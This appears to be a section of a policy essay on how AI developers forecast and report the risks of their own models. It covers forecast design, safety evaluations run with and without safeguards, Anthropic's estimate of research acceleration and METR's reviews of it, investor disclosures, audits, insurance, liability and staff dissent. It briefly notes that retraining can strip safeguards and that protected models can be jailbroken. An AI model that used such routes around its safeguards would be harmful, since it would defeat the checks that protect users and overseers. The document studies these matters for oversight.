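| Choice | What the developer forecasts | Honest forecast |
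|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Harm within three months | 0.76% |
| Question | Four equally likely kinds of harm, each with its own forecast | 0.76% each |
| Grader | Harm that its reviewers rate as severe, if they give 30% of cases that rating | 0.9% |
| Data | Harm in which it publicly confirms its model's role, if it confirms 30% of cases | 0.9% |

No scoring rule would penalise any of these forecasts, because they are all honest. The remedy is for a regulator or standards body to set the same question, time horizon, grading rules and data source for every developer. It would also have to set one limit for the total risk, so that developers couldn't divide the risk into pieces that each fall below it.

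Which version of a model developers test also matters. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed leading companies' safety reports and found that they rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. Google had published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, even though customers could retrain two versions of the model on any data they liked, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Anthropic had reported results for a "low-refusal" version but not for the version with safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 included both kinds of results.

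That review is from early 2025, and companies have published much more since, but it still shows how a forecast can be accurate and unhelpful. A low rate of harmful answers from the protected model is little help in predicting what happens after a jailbreak. Tests of the unprotected model may find a high rate, but they give little indication of how often anyone will succeed in jailbreaking the protected one.

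### Sponsors' forecasts in other fields

People in the same organisation can forecast the same risk very differently. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

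Builders have a longer record of forecasting the results of their own projects than AI developers do. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten went over the estimate, and actual costs averaged 28% above estimates across all the projects. They concluded that promoters were misleading the public, because honest errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink with experience. Selection could explain part of the pattern without dishonesty. If governments tend to approve the projects with the lowest estimates, they will mostly build ones whose estimates happened to be too low. A release gate based on developers' forecasts would likewise favor models whose harm had been underestimated.

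Evidence from drug trials concerns results rather than forecasts, but it suggests how developers' forecasts could be biased. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that company-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely than others to report that a product worked. The sponsored studies were not generally worse by the usual measures of quality, which suggests that the bias comes from choices such as which rival treatment to compare a drug with. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides which questions to forecast.

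### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

The best-documented AI case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This is not a forecast of harm, but the company's automated-research threshold depends on it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold requires a doubling of progress, which Anthropic measures against the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much.

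In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

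METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

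Strategic reporting would produce a public figure just below a threshold, but so would an honest estimate of 1.97. People with no stake in Anthropic's threshold had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected much, and the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's later central estimate was about two, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three.

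The difference between the two versions of the report is therefore better evidence of a problem than the estimate itself. Anthropic told an outside evaluator about a doubt that it left out of its public summary, and the doubt concerned the point that determined whether the threshold was met.

Sincere beliefs inside a company can be badly wrong too. METR had already criticised the argument about risk from automated research in Anthropic's February report, partly because it relied on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. In informal polls in October, staff said that the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different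 things, and a forecaster who confused them would be wrong by a factor of six.

### What companies disclose to investors

US securities law allows a broader test of what companies admit, because listed companies must describe their material risks in regular filings and can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents in which a listed company had provided or deployed the system. It sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, then checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk beforehand or in its next filing.

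| Kind of incident | Company had disclosed the risk type beforehand | Company disclosed it neither before nor after |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 45% | 50% |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 62% | 33% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 1% | 98% |

Companies that disclose more risks would match more incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents. Chance alone would have produced advance warnings for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The low figure for harms to society is therefore more striking. They think companies disclose a risk when it could cost them money, and disinformation rarely gives any one person a reason to sue.

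Fraud fits this explanation. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 42% of fraud incidents, most of which involved other people misusing their systems, for example to run deepfake scam ads on Facebook. The victims lose the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

These omissions show that a disclosure rule written for investors will miss many of the harms that a release decision should consider. They don't show that companies broke the law or hid what they knew. The legal test is whether a reasonable investor would want to know, and a scam that ruins a hundred families may not matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

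The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Part of this improvement may come from broader boilerplate, because almost half of the valid matches between incidents and filings relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

### Whether harsher penalties breed overestimates

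The incentive to overestimate that Chan warns about could be large if a regulator punished low forecasts more heavily than high ones. Suppose the regulator multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the harm happens. A developer that believes the risk is *p* then minimises its expected penalty by reporting

*q* = 10*p* ÷ (10*p* + 1 − *p*)

A developer that believes the risk is 3% does best by reporting about 24%. The regulator knows the formula, so it could work backwards from 24% to 3%. But journalists and customers would see only the alarming number, and a release threshold of 1% would block a model that the developer thought had a 0.11% risk.

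Companies also exaggerate risk through vague warnings. Studies cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' warnings about cybersecurity were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn about the risk whether or not they were especially exposed. A developer's forecasts would be similarly uninformative if it gave every model a 20% chance of causing serious harm. Regulators can discourage this by rewarding forecasts that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, but they need enough outcomes to judge whether forecasts do so.

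### Preregistration and outside audit

Because OpenAI preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, readers could see that its later corrections had weakened its own result. But a developer can still preregister an easy question, or file many forecasts and publicise only the best ones. A public register that listed every forecast, including the failures, would address the selective publicity but wouldn't stop developers from choosing easy questions.

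If a developer forecasts the result of a test it runs itself, it could also adjust the result to match the forecast, as Chan points out. Having an outside body run the test removes most of that risk.

Outside audits of real outcomes can use small samples when a problem is common. If 3% of a model's replies break a rule but the developer's grader flags only 0.9%, an auditor who checked 1,000 random replies would find about 30 violations, while the grader would flag about nine. For a behaviour that occurs 25 times in 100,000 replies, the auditor would have to check about 120,000 replies to find 30 cases. Audits of serious harm also need information from hospitals, police and insurers, because a developer's logs don't show what happened afterwards.

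There is some evidence that making outcomes public changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two cases in which outsiders could check the numbers. Research showed that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and an independent audit led AI companies to narrow the gaps in their systems' error rates.

Outside reviewers often can't check AI risk assessments independently of the developer. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the three reviewers kept their conclusions.

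METR got far more access for its study of acceleration. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers when the redactions affected its findings, but not what they concealed. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, particularly for anyone who worries about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

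METR is not fully independent of the companies either. It says on its website that several of them have given it access and free use of their models, which it uses in its research. A company could later refuse access if it disliked METR's results. Forecasters with a legal right to the data, like Abaluck's outside evaluators, would not have that problem. Mowshowitz supports a more immediate version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

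Independent forecasters lack a developer's motive to understate a risk, but they still make mistakes. METR's staff had no product to sell, yet the acceleration surprised them.

### Insurance and liability

An insurer has a direct reason to get the probability right, because it loses money if it charges too little. If there is a 3% risk of a harm that would exhaust a $1 billion policy, the fair premium is $30 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. A developer that told the regulator the risk was 0.9% while paying a premium that implied 3% would need to explain the difference.

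After paying the premium, the developer would still keep $70 million of its $100 million gain, so the premium alone would not stop the release. It would cancel the gain only if the policy covered about $3.3 billion. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions for businesses that use AI agents is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data, standards and contracts. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so this view may be optimistic.

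The same report finds that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under older policies that don't clearly include or exclude it. Insurers have not priced this "silent" cover, so the premiums don't reflect any forecast of that risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether, which protects them but leaves regulators without a price they could use to estimate the risk.

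Insurers also lack useful loss records, because AI agents are changing quickly. The length of tasks they can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues suggest setting prices partly from tests of the AI system, much as cyber insurers can use the results of simulated attacks. If the developer ran those tests, the price would depend partly on the developer's choice of questions and graders.

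Insurance works worst for the largest harms. Over 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues propose arrangements such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster, and government support. Government support could weaken the incentive to forecast well unless the developer still paid a large part of the loss.

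The same arithmetic applies to liability, without an insurer. A developer that expected to pay at least $3.3 billion if the 3% risk came true would no longer expect the release to be profitable. The main attraction of liability is that it affects the release decision even if the developer's reported forecast is dishonest. But if victims could prove the model's role in only one case in ten, the payment in that case would have to be $33 billion, and a small developer would go bankrupt before paying that much. Liability also does little about disinformation and other harms where no individual has a strong claim. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest fines from public authorities for those harms.

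### When a candid forecast becomes evidence

Liability can also discourage developers from forecasting harm. If a company wrote that its model had a 3% chance of contributing to a deadly attack on a hospital and then released it, a victim's lawyer could show the document to a jury as proof that the company knew about the risk. The company's lawyers would probably prefer that it write "unlikely" instead of a number, or not write a forecast at all.

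Developers can also face legal risks if they stay silent about possible harm. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. A written forecast might even help a careful developer in court if it showed that the company had assessed the risk, added safeguards and met the regulator's conditions for release.

Lawmakers could protect forecasts from use in lawsuits. US law does something similar for aviation, keeping the federal accident board's conclusions out of damages suits so that investigators can be frank. Trout and colleagues similarly want governments to clarify liability and make voluntary incident reporting easier. But complete protection would go too far, because it would also cover a company that forecast a 30% risk and ignored it. A narrower rule could protect only forecasts that the developer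 filed before release and acted on.

### Staff who disagree with the official forecast

NASA's official estimate left out something its engineers knew. A developer could look for similar disagreement by letting staff trade anonymously on questions about its next model. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that staff markets at Google, Ford and a third company were more accurate than forecasts by the companies' experts, with up to 25% less squared error. However, Google's markets were too optimistic. At an AI company, staff who own shares would have much the same conflict of interest as their employer, and those who feared being identified might not trade.

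A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why employees might be afraid to forecast harm from their company's products. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

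The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason for Korbak's dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

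Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence, because OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled. The three may have broken a rule, and their colleagues may also now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. That caution would matter for forecasting even if OpenAI's account is correct.

California's frontier AI law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It doesn't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator, and a 3% forecast that an employee thinks should be 6% may not count as such a danger. Companies also have legitimate secrets, including details that would help attackers, so a general right to disclose would be hard to defend.

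A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by collecting sealed forecasts from a random group of the developer's technical staff before each release. The staff would answer the same question as the official forecast, without attaching documents, and the regulator would publish only the median. In a small safety team, managers might still guess who gave the highest number.
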